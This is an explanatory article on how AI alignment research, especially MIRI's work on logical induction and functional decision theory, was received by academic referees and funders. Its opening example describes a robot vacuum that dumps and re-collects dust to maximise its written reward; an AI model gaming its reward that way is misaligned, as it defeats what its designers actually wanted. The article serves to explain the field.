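# The academic legitimacy of AI alignment research and its reception in other disciplines

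## What formal alignment research is and how academic fields accept work

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. The term also refers to research on that problem. Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers disagree about the boundaries of AI safety. Much of the early theoretical work on alignment came from a small Californian non-profit and from internet forums. Philosophers, computer scientists and other academics later judged this work by the standards of their own disciplines.

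A stock example is a robot vacuum cleaner that an engineer rewards for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot could earn the most by emptying its bag onto the carpet and cleaning up the same dust repeatedly. It would be maximising the reward she wrote down without malfunctioning, but she wanted a clean floor. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's central aim as aligning systems with "intended rather than specified rewards", which is hard because people struggle to spell out everything their goals take for granted.

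### What makes the work formal

Alignment research is formal when it states its claims as definitions, models and theorems, which someone with no connection to the researchers can check. In the vacuum cleaner example, let R be the reward the engineer wrote down and U be what she cares about. The robot picks the policy (the rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected R. One formal question is under what conditions that policy also scores well on U. Another is how a robot that does not know U could infer it by watching her, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

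The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, called a problem a "math problem" if it could be stated precisely. "Philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing for that (MIRI, 2013). Its example of a math problem was an obstacle to self-modification that comes from Löb's theorem. A program about to rewrite itself should first prove that the new version is safe. If the new version will act whenever it finds a proof that an action is safe, the old version has to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever an equally strong system proves is true, so the old program can prove this only about a successor that reasons in a weaker system.

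MIRI hoped that philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as questions about information did through the work of Claude Shannon and questions about rational choice did through that of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) adds a second step, from mathematics to engineering. The first step is the harder one for an outsider to judge. A referee can accept a whole proof and still reject the model, because the proof shows only that the theorem follows from its definitions, not that the definitions capture the original concern.

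### How disciplines certify work

In philosophy, the main sign that the field accepts a piece of work is its publication in a refereed journal. The author sends an anonymous manuscript to one journal at a time. The editor may reject it immediately or send it to specialist referees and base the decision on their reports. Referees ask whether the paper uses terms in their established senses, engages with the existing literature and meets the objections a specialist would raise. They can also ask for a rewrite, sometimes more than once, so the process may take years.

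Computer science relies much more on refereed conferences. Everyone submits by the same deadline, several reviewers score each paper, the authors can usually write a short reply, and a decision follows within a few months. The largest machine learning conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of papers. The timetable leaves little room for the long exchange between author and referee that a philosophy journal allows, and it probably favours papers whose contribution a busy reviewer can see quickly. These conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject with lighter review. A workshop paper counts for much less on an academic's record than one in the main proceedings.

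Preprints and forums fall outside both systems. A preprint server such as arXiv screens papers but does not referee them. On forums such as LessWrong, readers vote and comment, often within hours. Speed was part of the attraction. According to MIRI, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers commented on one of its draft results within hours of the institute posting it on its blog.

In 2011, forum members argued about how much is lost without referees, under a post titled *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (SIAI was MIRI's earlier name). One quoted a speaker's maxim that unpublished work "might be correct, but it's not science". Others cited Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. A third commenter pointed out that Perelman's case is a poor one to generalise from, since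 hardly any preprint resembles his. It does show that mathematicians can accept a proof by checking it themselves. Philosophical arguments can't be checked in an equivalent way, and readers from outside the specialism rely more on the journal's name.

Acceptance can mean several things, and it helps to separate three levels. This sorting is the reference's own.

- **A result** gains acceptance when a paper passes review.
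- **A problem** gains acceptance when a discipline thinks the question worth its time.
- **A field** gains acceptance when the subject has its own venues, posts and funds.

A field can easily accept work at one level without accepting it at another. MIRI relied on this when it noted that a mathematician might enjoy a crisply stated problem whether or not it seemed socially important. A logic journal could publish a theorem about self-trust for its mathematical interest, even if its editors had no view on dangerous machines.

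### From a non-profit to the universities

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2004 it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. From 2006 to early 2013 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

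The distance from universities was partly deliberate. According to a later forum post, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the early community thought academia was not ready to create a new research field of this kind. The 2011 post gave more practical reasons. It said that journal articles took time, money and expertise, that journals were unreceptive to novel work, and that papers on websites seemed to have had more influence than those in journals. It was also easier to collaborate with academics who had already overcome the obstacles to publishing. Several readers disagreed. One who had been through peer review as an author replied that referees' criticisms improve a paper and stop its author from misdescribing rival positions or reviewing the literature selectively.

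In 2013 MIRI took its present name, cut back its outreach and turned to mathematical research. One reason it gave was that its work on strategy (how AI might develop and what to do about it) had attracted little interest in universities because it was speculative, crossed disciplines and rested on assumptions other researchers might not share. Mathematical work did not require them to share those assumptions. A participant in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* gave a blunter reason, that someone had to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

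In the first year, the work was still far from the academic mainstream. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports five workshops with 35 researchers, almost all under 30. Fifteen had a doctorate and three held a faculty post. MIRI's own subjective estimate was that it had made about as much public progress that year as in all its earlier years combined. When its staff approached the senior researchers they most wanted, perhaps the most common complaint was that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of reading.

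In the same review, MIRI also found related earlier academic work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Economists and computer scientists had studied how agents might cooperate with copies of themselves, and there was a literature on "adjustable autonomy", the question of how much independence to give a machine. So at the second level, some of the problems already had a place in academic fields under other names.

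Two established academics gave the subject a standing that MIRI could not. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. MIRI conceded in 2013 that it could not match the prestige of an elite university. MIRI (2014) planned to leave most public outreach to Bostrom's institute, Russell, and groups at Cambridge and MIT, and to keep the technical work for itself. MIRI (2016) still described its aim as "a deeper and more formal understanding" of smarter-than-human systems. That year Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had outside specialists review MIRI's papers.

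By 2021 alignment had a regular place at academic meetings. Andrus and colleagues found workshops and panels on AI safety at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the largest AI conferences, but no independent conference for the field. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) say the same in nearly the same words in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, but the two papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent evidence. Research on fairness in machine learning also started with a workshop at a larger conference, and it has had its own conference since 2017. Alignment has since gained a dedicated track at AAAI and a journal, the Alignment Journal. Such gains can be lost, as when the Oxford institute closed in April 2024.

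### The dispute over academia's contribution

Counting only people who describe their work as alignment may understate what universities do. That is the case made in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020. Its writer set the small group of dedicated safety researchers against the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists estimated to work on AI, and asked what share of the latter's work is relevant to controlling very advanced systems. The model is

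SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where SR is the relevant share of academic AI research. C is the share of work that makes systems more capable, and CS the part of it that also helps short-term safety. S is the share devoted to short-term safety directly, and SL the part of short-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. The writer then discounted each unit of academic work by 80 per cent, and still concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated researchers'.

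Some invented numbers show why. If the field has 90,000 researchers and only half a per cent of their work is relevant, that is equivalent to 450 people, or 90 after the discount. The post counts 94 people who had written for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, since late 2018, and only 37 of them worked on the subject full-time. The argument depends mostly on the field's size, but with a discount of 99 per cent the same 450 academics would count as fewer than five. SL is also a factor in both terms of the formula, so the whole estimate falls to zero if short-term work does nothing for the long-term problem, as the writer acknowledged.

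The main reply, from a commenter named Buck, challenged the discount. He thought that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. He also pointed out that the post listed nine academic contributions over roughly two decades, while its writer had named two from the dedicated group in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. The writer answered that the nine were just ones that had come to mind. Nobody in the exchange had a measure of value to replace the headcounts, so the estimates on both sides are little more than informed guesses.

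A second argument concerns what academia rewards. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that the community should publish more refereed papers because writing them forces people to give concrete solutions to concrete problems. It also describes academia as the way the world tells knowledge from quackery. One commenter replied that the pressure to publish pushes researchers away from the core difficulties and towards subproblems that yield a paper quickly and whatever they can do with current systems. Another expected that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on its professors' existing work and relabel that work.

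Even the critics agreed that it was worth drawing academic talent towards the problem. One commenter proposed that the alignment community should supply well-defined problems and leave universities to solve them. Another doubted that academics had any special advantage at solving such problems, since company researchers had made a disproportionate share of the progress on mechanistic interpretability (working out how a trained model computes its answers). Another doubt was whether anyone could define the problems that well without leaving out the part that mattered. MIRI's experience in 2013 partly supports each side. It had found academic precedents for all its problems. But it also judged, in an assessment of its own work, that most new progress came from people who approached the problems with AI in mind, and that others could work very close to the subject without producing anything useful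 to it. Academics mostly read papers that are at least on arXiv, according to *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, so an insight that stays on a forum may never reach the people who could assess it.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Some of the formal work that academic referees later reviewed belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, where much of the debate is between two rival views. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, a person who enjoys smoking may smoke, since abstaining could not change her genes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news if one learned one had done it. EDT seems to imply that she should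 not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she carries the gene.

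## The 2016 outside review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's papers

In 2016 a group of computer scientists read MIRI's papers in detail for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much money to give the institute. The papers they read were about how to reason about what a program will output before anyone has run it. MIRI's decision theory depends on this kind of reasoning.

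Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's research unusually hard to assess. Much of it fell between academic subfields, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. So it set up its own refereeing process, and later published reports on three of the papers without the reviewers' names.

### How the review worked

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four were papers, one of them still a draft, and the fifth was logical induction, an unpublished result that MIRI presented in person. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more new researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work on which MIRI might have collaborated with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

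The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each written paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed from outside, but Open Philanthropy lists only seven outside reviews, two each for three of the papers and one for the fourth, and does not explain the difference. Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after hearing it presented. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its bearing on safety. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

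Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) reproduces the review forms, which had different questions for the professors and the advisers. The professors, who were the outside reviewers, had to say whether a result was new and sound, and how long a competent person would need to derive something similar. The advisers had to say whether the paper dealt with a real obstacle to safe AI and how much it did to address it. One paper did well on the first set of questions and badly on the second.

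### Logical uncertainty

Four of the five items concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth one could compute but has not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because its input could depend on a coin toss we didn't see, which we can learn about only by observation. Or we might be unsure because we have not worked out what the program does. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which we can determine by reasoning alone.

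Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because in logic anything implies a true statement. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be zero by the same reasoning. Yet a sensible person who hasn't done the calculation would say about 10 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950, so the problem had an academic history before MIRI took it up.

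MIRI cared about how to judge calculations without finishing them because an advanced AI will constantly have to do this for lack of time, including for the calculations of programs like itself. Soares (2016) argued in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that a theory of such judgements would make it easier to build systems whose reasoning people can understand.

Two of the reviewed papers each addressed half of the problem. "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors, gave a method that respects logical relations between statements. If two statements are known to exclude each other, the probabilities it assigns them should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has proved either. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, gave a method that respects observed patterns.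 Given enough digits of π, it should assign about the same probability to a later digit being a 5 as to its being a 3.

"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the one paper on a different subject. It addressed an obstacle that follows from Löb's theorem, which is that a program that acts on proofs can't prove that an equally strong successor is reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy of limited trust, in which a version that can go through n rounds of checking its successors can approve one that can go through n − 1. Each extra level requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. They implemented this as software in HOL, a logic that computer scientists use for machine-checked proofs.

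### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. It said its advisers likened all the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison was harsh because MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, although the five items were only part of its output and the selection favoured recent hires.

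The theorem-proving paper was the exception. Its one outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer praised the writing and wanted someone to support further work, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

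A specialist accepted the paper's result, but the advisers who read it, who worked on AI safety, were much less interested in its purpose. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still felt "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb. The paper was probably easier for a specialist to accept because it had a natural audience. Researchers in theorem proving had been studying related questions for years, a refereed conference had already published the paper in 2015, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL.

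The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy called its own low estimate of the agenda's value "particularly tentative". One reason for its doubt was that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

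Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had also considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Its staff thought they could argue for any annual amount from zero to $1.5 million. They chose to give something less because of the papers than because the reviewers might be wrong and MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

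Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It thought this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on safety for fear of being associated with MIRI. It gave no examples or numbers, so it is hard to tell how many researchers reacted like this or whether they would otherwise have taken an interest. The published reviews offer little support for the idea. One professor, who disliked MIRI's choice of problems, wrote that its people were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", yet was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" they worked in. However, researchers put off by MIRI's manner would probably not have agreed to review its papers in detail.

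### The complaints and the replies

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to 24 passages from the reviews, and he conceded a good deal.

Several reviewers could not see why MIRI had picked these problems. The professor just quoted saw no reason to think that the conditions in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones. One condition concerns endless sequences of statements in which each implies the next. The reviewer asked why anyone should care about such sequences, since neither real decision makers nor people designing tools to help them seem to need them. Soares answered that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the standard methods of computer science, in the hope that some deep problems were neglected rather than hard. He agreed that neither paper on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. MIRI was interested because the simplest method for respecting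 logical relations turned out to conflict with the simplest method for learning patterns, which a reviewer with only one of the two papers could hardly have seen.

Another outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some older methods treat these as independent guesses, so the probability that all of them hold is zero. If each had a probability of one half, the probability that ten of them hold would be about one in a thousand. A reasoner can't condition on something it considers impossible, so a reasoner using one of these methods can't take the axioms of arithmetic as given and reason from them. The method in "Inductive Coherence" gives the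 axioms together a positive probability.

Running time drew the most technical objections. The number of steps the algorithm takes is doubly exponential in n, the setting that controls how refined its answer is. If the count were 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, n = 5 would take about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone who stopped the algorithm early would not know how far the current answer was from the final one, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could calculate this distance. A reviewer of the other paper thought that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, since the question arises from a shortage of it.

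Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. It started from ideal prediction methods that no computer can run, such as Solomonoff induction, which weighs every program that could have produced the data. In that context, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. This is a fair answer to a complaint about speed, but it does not address a safety problem that one adviser had raised. A system could meet the condition in "Inductive Coherence" and still declare itself certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake given more time. An AI that acts after limited thinking might never get that time. Soares said that MIRI was not aiming for perfection and used simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

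"Asymptotic Convergence" received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of the main theorem and wrote that its validity "cannot be established", though considerable effort could probably repair it. Another thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax" and said he agreed with "pretty much all of" the harsher review. Taylor wrote clarifications, which MIRI added to the online version.

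Soares did not concede every point. The first of these reviewers had asked why the paper left out the simplest standard technique, which is to average several predictors and give more weight to those that have done best so far. Soares pointed to a case in the paper where this technique fails. In that case, one toss of a fair coin determines the correct answer for a whole run of predictions. By the end of a run of heads, the technique gives almost all the weight to the predictor that always says heads, even though the next toss is equally likely to be tails.

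The most fundamental disagreement was about deep learning. As an example of what good research in this area looks like by default, one adviser described work on Q-learning, a popular method by which a program learns from trial and error. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good the program's situation is. Researchers developed a fix, double Q-learning, which later improved the performance of modern neural networks. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but thought the machine learning community would do such work without MIRI. Some advisers expected AI to run on rules of thumb. Soares replied that a rule of thumb approximates something, and that if the thing it approximates would not work, the approximation probably would not either.

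He thought two differences of opinion explained most of the gap. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI people build first. Both views are forecasts about a technology, so checking proofs could not have settled them.

### What Soares had predicted

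Before the reviews began, Soares gave Open Philanthropy his forecasts of how outside reviewers would respond, as percentages for "bad", "meh" and "good".

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20 / 60 / 20 | Two outside reviewers, neither impressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35 / 57 / 8 | Two outside reviewers, both negative |
| "Optimal Predictors" (the draft) | 40 / 35 / 25 | Very mixed, counting outside reviewers and advisers together |
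| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25 / 65 / 10 | One outside reviewer, strongly positive |

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and their criticisms reasonable, and said that the reviews mostly matched these low-confidence forecasts. The reviews of the first two papers did. But Soares had given the theorem-proving paper only one chance in ten of a good reception, and expected some readers to dismiss it as an attempt at something Gödel had shown to be impossible. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. He thought a sixth piece of work, on how agents can learn to predict each other in games, had the best chance with outside reviewers, at 40 per cent or more, but it did not make the final list.

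MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer conversations, whether or not it had made real progress. In comments written before the review, which Soares reproduced, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. He thought a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think "Oh I could have thought of that". If he was right, one can infer little about a paper's value from the estimate of a day or two for a graduate student. But a group that was making no progress could give the same warning, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the group had made progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the warning and said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having.

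### The logical induction criterion

MIRI said that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, which no outside reviewer had seen. It released the full paper on logical induction in September 2016, days after the grant.

The idea behind "Logical Induction" comes from betting. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics. A bookmaker who has worked out a digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, so the only way to be safe is to know every logical truth. Garrabrant and his co-authors weakened the standard by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power and requiring only that none of them can win an unlimited amount.

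Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, build up the definition in steps.

1. A *pricing* gives each sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1. This is the reasoner's probability for the sentence, and also the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day. It represents a reasoner who keeps revising their opinions.
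3. A *deductive process* is a slow theorem prover. Each day it adds to a growing list of proved sentences.
4. A *trader* is a strategy that looks at each day's prices and decides which shares to buy and sell. The traders that count are those a computer can run in polynomial time, which means that the work on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
5. A trader *exploits* the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. On any day, the possible values are those that fit what the theorem prover has established so far.

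A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits it, and a reasoner that sets such a market's prices is called a logical inductor.

For example, a market might always price the statements "the nth digit of π is a 7" at $0.20 for very large n, where no quick method predicts the digit. About one in ten of these statements is true, so a trader that sells ten shares takes in $2.00 and pays out $1.00 on average, a gain of $0.10 a share. If the price stayed at $0.20 forever, the trader could repeat this without end, risking only small amounts at a time, and its profit would have no limit. A logical inductor therefore has to lower the price, but not too far, because at $0.05 a trader that buys shares would gain an average of $0.05 on each. The price has to settle near $0.10, which matches the probability a sensible person would give, even though the definition of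 a logical inductor doesn't refer to frequencies.

A similar argument shows that the reasoner's price for every sentence converges. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60, earning 0.20 each time without ever learning whether the sentence was true. No trader can do this indefinitely, so the price must eventually settle.

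The main theorem is that a computer can produce such a market for any deductive process. In outline, the algorithm gives each possible trader a limited budget, combines them all into one trader, and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders have to respond to prices continuously.

Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, including good calibration, trust in its own future beliefs and never being certain of something without proof. They designed logical inductors around two of these, that a computer can run them and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and proved that the other ten follow. This partly answers the professor who had asked why MIRI's earlier conditions were the right ones, since a single condition with a long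 history in probability theory yields the rest.

The algorithm does not resolve the complaints about running time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described it as "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The adviser's worry about an AI that must act after a limited amount of thought therefore still applies.

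### The 2017 grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the rate Open Philanthropy had turned down the year before.

Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was what it called a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of the funder's close advisers shared that high opinion. Nobody comparable had previously been as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. A smaller reason was that the funder had by then made several other grants in the area, so a large one would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

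Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now found it much easier to defend the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably back a long shot on those grounds, but they would not normally be enough for a journal editor, who has to decide whether a paper is correct and worth reading.

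A philosopher of science who studies how funders choose projects objected to the decision in a forum post, *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*. No peer-reviewed journal had published "Logical Induction", and the philosopher could find no journal article by MIRI since 2015. The grant was more than double a starting grant from the European Research Council, one of Europe's more prestigious awards for younger researchers, and Open Philanthropy's public explanation was a few paragraphs long. The philosopher argued that a panel of experts should judge a project's methods, that the applicants' publication record should count, and that an open call would let a funder compare rival proposals. When the philosopher asked about the criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning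 or the expert's name.

The objection about secrecy is stronger than the one about journals. Open Philanthropy used a panel in 2016, and anyone can read the reports on the published papers alongside Soares's replies and judge who argued better in each exchange. For the 2017 review, outsiders know only that one well-regarded person liked the result. Journal publication would have given some reassurance about the proofs, but it would not have shown a funder whether logical induction makes AI any safer, the question that had divided the advisers.

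### Where the result went next

The paper did reach academic audiences by other routes. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online series in which theoretical computer scientists circulate new work, lists it under 21 September 2016 among its reports tagged with logical uncertainty. At Cambridge, a speaker presented the construction and its implications for alignment in a talk that the university advertised as *Logical Induction*. The shortened 2017 version appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge that draws philosophers, economists and computer scientists. This was a step towards acceptance, though a limited one. Garrabrant and colleagues left out the proofs for lack of space and referred readers to the full paper, so a referee who read only the conference submission could not have checked the theorems.

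MIRI's own first use for the work was in decision theory. Soares gave the example of two copies of an AI that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Each copy should reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. But both copies run the same fixed program, whose output is a mathematical fact. If the program in fact betrays, it is mathematically impossible for it to cooperate. To weigh its options, the AI has to assign sensible probabilities to both suppositions before it has worked out which one is impossible. Soares considered a theory of logical uncertainty a prerequisite for that, and said the recent progress had already suggested some very early ideas in decision theory. Functional decision theory, which MIRI's researchers presented to philosophers, relies on suppositions of the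 same kind.

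## Why a philosophy journal rejected "Functional Decision Theory"

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares presented it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a replacement for causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). A philosophy journal rejected a version of their paper after a round of revisions. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed it and later published most of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*.

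### How the theory works

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave A behind. The predictor has now gone. The agent can take B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

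One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers usually find B empty and leave with $1,000, but one time in 100 the predictor is wrong and they get $1,001,000. Their average is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under CDT the agent should still take both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, taking only B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A follower of EDT takes only B, because that choice would be evidence that B is full.

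A follower of FDT also takes one box, but for a different reason. She thinks of her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns a choice. The predictor has in effect worked out what this function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. So when the agent imagines her function returning "two boxes", she imagines both her act and the prediction being different. She compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box.

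The smoking case shows how FDT differs from EDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the common cause of smoking and cancer is an arterial lesion instead of a gene, and a lesion does not run or predict anyone's decision procedure. The agent can therefore imagine choosing differently while her risk of cancer stays the same, so she smokes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently both smoke and take one box.

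In formulas, the two theories differ in what the agent varies:

CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under a supposition, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a diagram with arrows showing what depends on what. The "do" operation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. The prediction depends on the output of the agent's function, which she sets under FDT, but not on her physical act, which she sets under CDT.

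FDT also differs from CDT in how it uses the observation x, and this difference leads to its strangest results. A follower of CDT updates her probabilities on x, while a follower of FDT treats x as an input to the function. For the follower of FDT, x determines which output she is choosing but does not rule out the situations in which she would have seen something else.

### Transparent boxes and blackmail

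Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B only after predicting that the agent would take B alone on seeing both full. When the agent sees the million in B, followers of CDT and EDT take the extra $1,000 as well, since they know what they will get. A follower of FDT leaves it, because she asks what her function should return for the input "both boxes full". If it returns "one box", the predictor probably filled B and she can expect about $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", B would probably be empty and she can expect only $11,000, a figure she uses even though she can see that B is full.

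Yudkowsky and Soares defend this choice by comparing it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. Followers of CDT and EDT know that they would not pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them to die. Many people think a rational traveller would pay. The payoffs match those of the transparent boxes, since in each case someone receives a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she is predicted to give up $1,000 afterwards. Anyone who would pay the driver but take both boxes therefore has to explain why the two cases differ.

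In a third case, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT pay when blackmailed because $1,000 is the smaller loss, which makes them good targets. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, so they are rarely blackmailed.

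She refuses even if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09 per cent of people who refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, while someone who pays always gets a letter and loses $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so she would pay.

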